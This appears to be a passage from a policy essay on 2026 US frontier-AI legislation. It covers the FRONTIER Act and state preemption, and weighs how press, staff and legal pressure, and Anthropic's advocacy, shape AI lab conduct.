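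The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would also have barred states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, proposed keeping any state law that protects people better than the bill does, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. For example, if the federal law required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, companies would have to follow only the federal schedule under the original bill, but would still need the yearly Illinois audit under Trahan's proposal.

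Trahan's version became more likely to advance after the November elections, when voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the president could still veto the bill. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, a development the July signatories feared.

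### Which pressure worked

Publicity worked fastest on OpenAI, which dropped a threat that it could not defend and did not need. It had little effect on Google's Pentagon contract, which the company was willing to defend and would have lost a lot by refusing. Like Amodei's race to the top, publicity gets companies to adopt the practices that require the least sacrifice. Journalists also need someone to leak the documents, and the people best placed to do so may lose their jobs for it.

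Staff have the most power when they act together and their employer can afford to give in. Google could give up Maven in 2018 and remain hugely profitable. Employees may also use their power against oversight, as OpenAI's did in 2023 to get Altman reinstated. This power may not last if labs automate much of their research, as the July signatories expected, because the labs would then depend less on the researchers who might walk out.

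Only officials with legal authority made a lab's leaders give up something they badly wanted to keep. They needed a law that already applied, which is why the attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI but nobody could make Google honour its pledge on weapons. Legal pressure is also slow compared with the labs, which release new models every few months. OpenAI's restructuring took ten months to settle, and whistleblowers have waited more than two years for a federal law.

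Pressure from staff, the press and governments can in principle influence a company without anyone founding a new lab. But most decisions about training and release break no law and never reach the newspapers. A researcher inside the company who loses an argument about testing, for example, usually can't turn to an attorney general and has only her own influence.

### Whether careful labs make laws easier to pass

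Anthropic's defenders can reply that pressure from governments works better because Anthropic exists. Lawmakers hesitate to require what an industry calls impossible, and that claim is weaker when one company already does it. When California wrote its law in 2025, the leading labs had already published safety policies, so the state could largely require them to continue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In June 2026, Amodei responded to Trump's request for voluntary model reviews by proposing mandatory third-party testing. A safety researcher at a university can make the same proposal, but she can't show legislators a profitable company that would accept it.

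The most common criticism is that a rich company supports regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) asks why Anthropic is calling for rules, and answers that established firms have the lawyers to deal with many different state laws while start-ups do not. This is a fair objection to a patchwork of a hundred measures, but it applies less to laws on frontier models, because hardly any start-ups train them. The June draft of the federal bill put its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties would not have applied even to Sutskever's company, which has billions of dollars in funding but no sales.

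Another worry is that a lab trusted on safety can persuade lawmakers to weaken a bill. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, including limits on the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. Legislators made several of the changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Anthropic may have made the bill more workable, or it may have helped remove the most important part of a bill that never became law.

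The measures that now have the best chance in Congress are ones the large labs can accept. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the big developers and safety advocates, and that these measures could move quickly. Anthropic probably helps such rules pass. Its support has achieved much less for rules that would cost every lab money, such as the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before a new model can help build the next one. His support for the wait is some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would have to wait too. But an equal wait for every lab would preserve the leader's advantage, and in late 2026 the leader may well be Anthropic.
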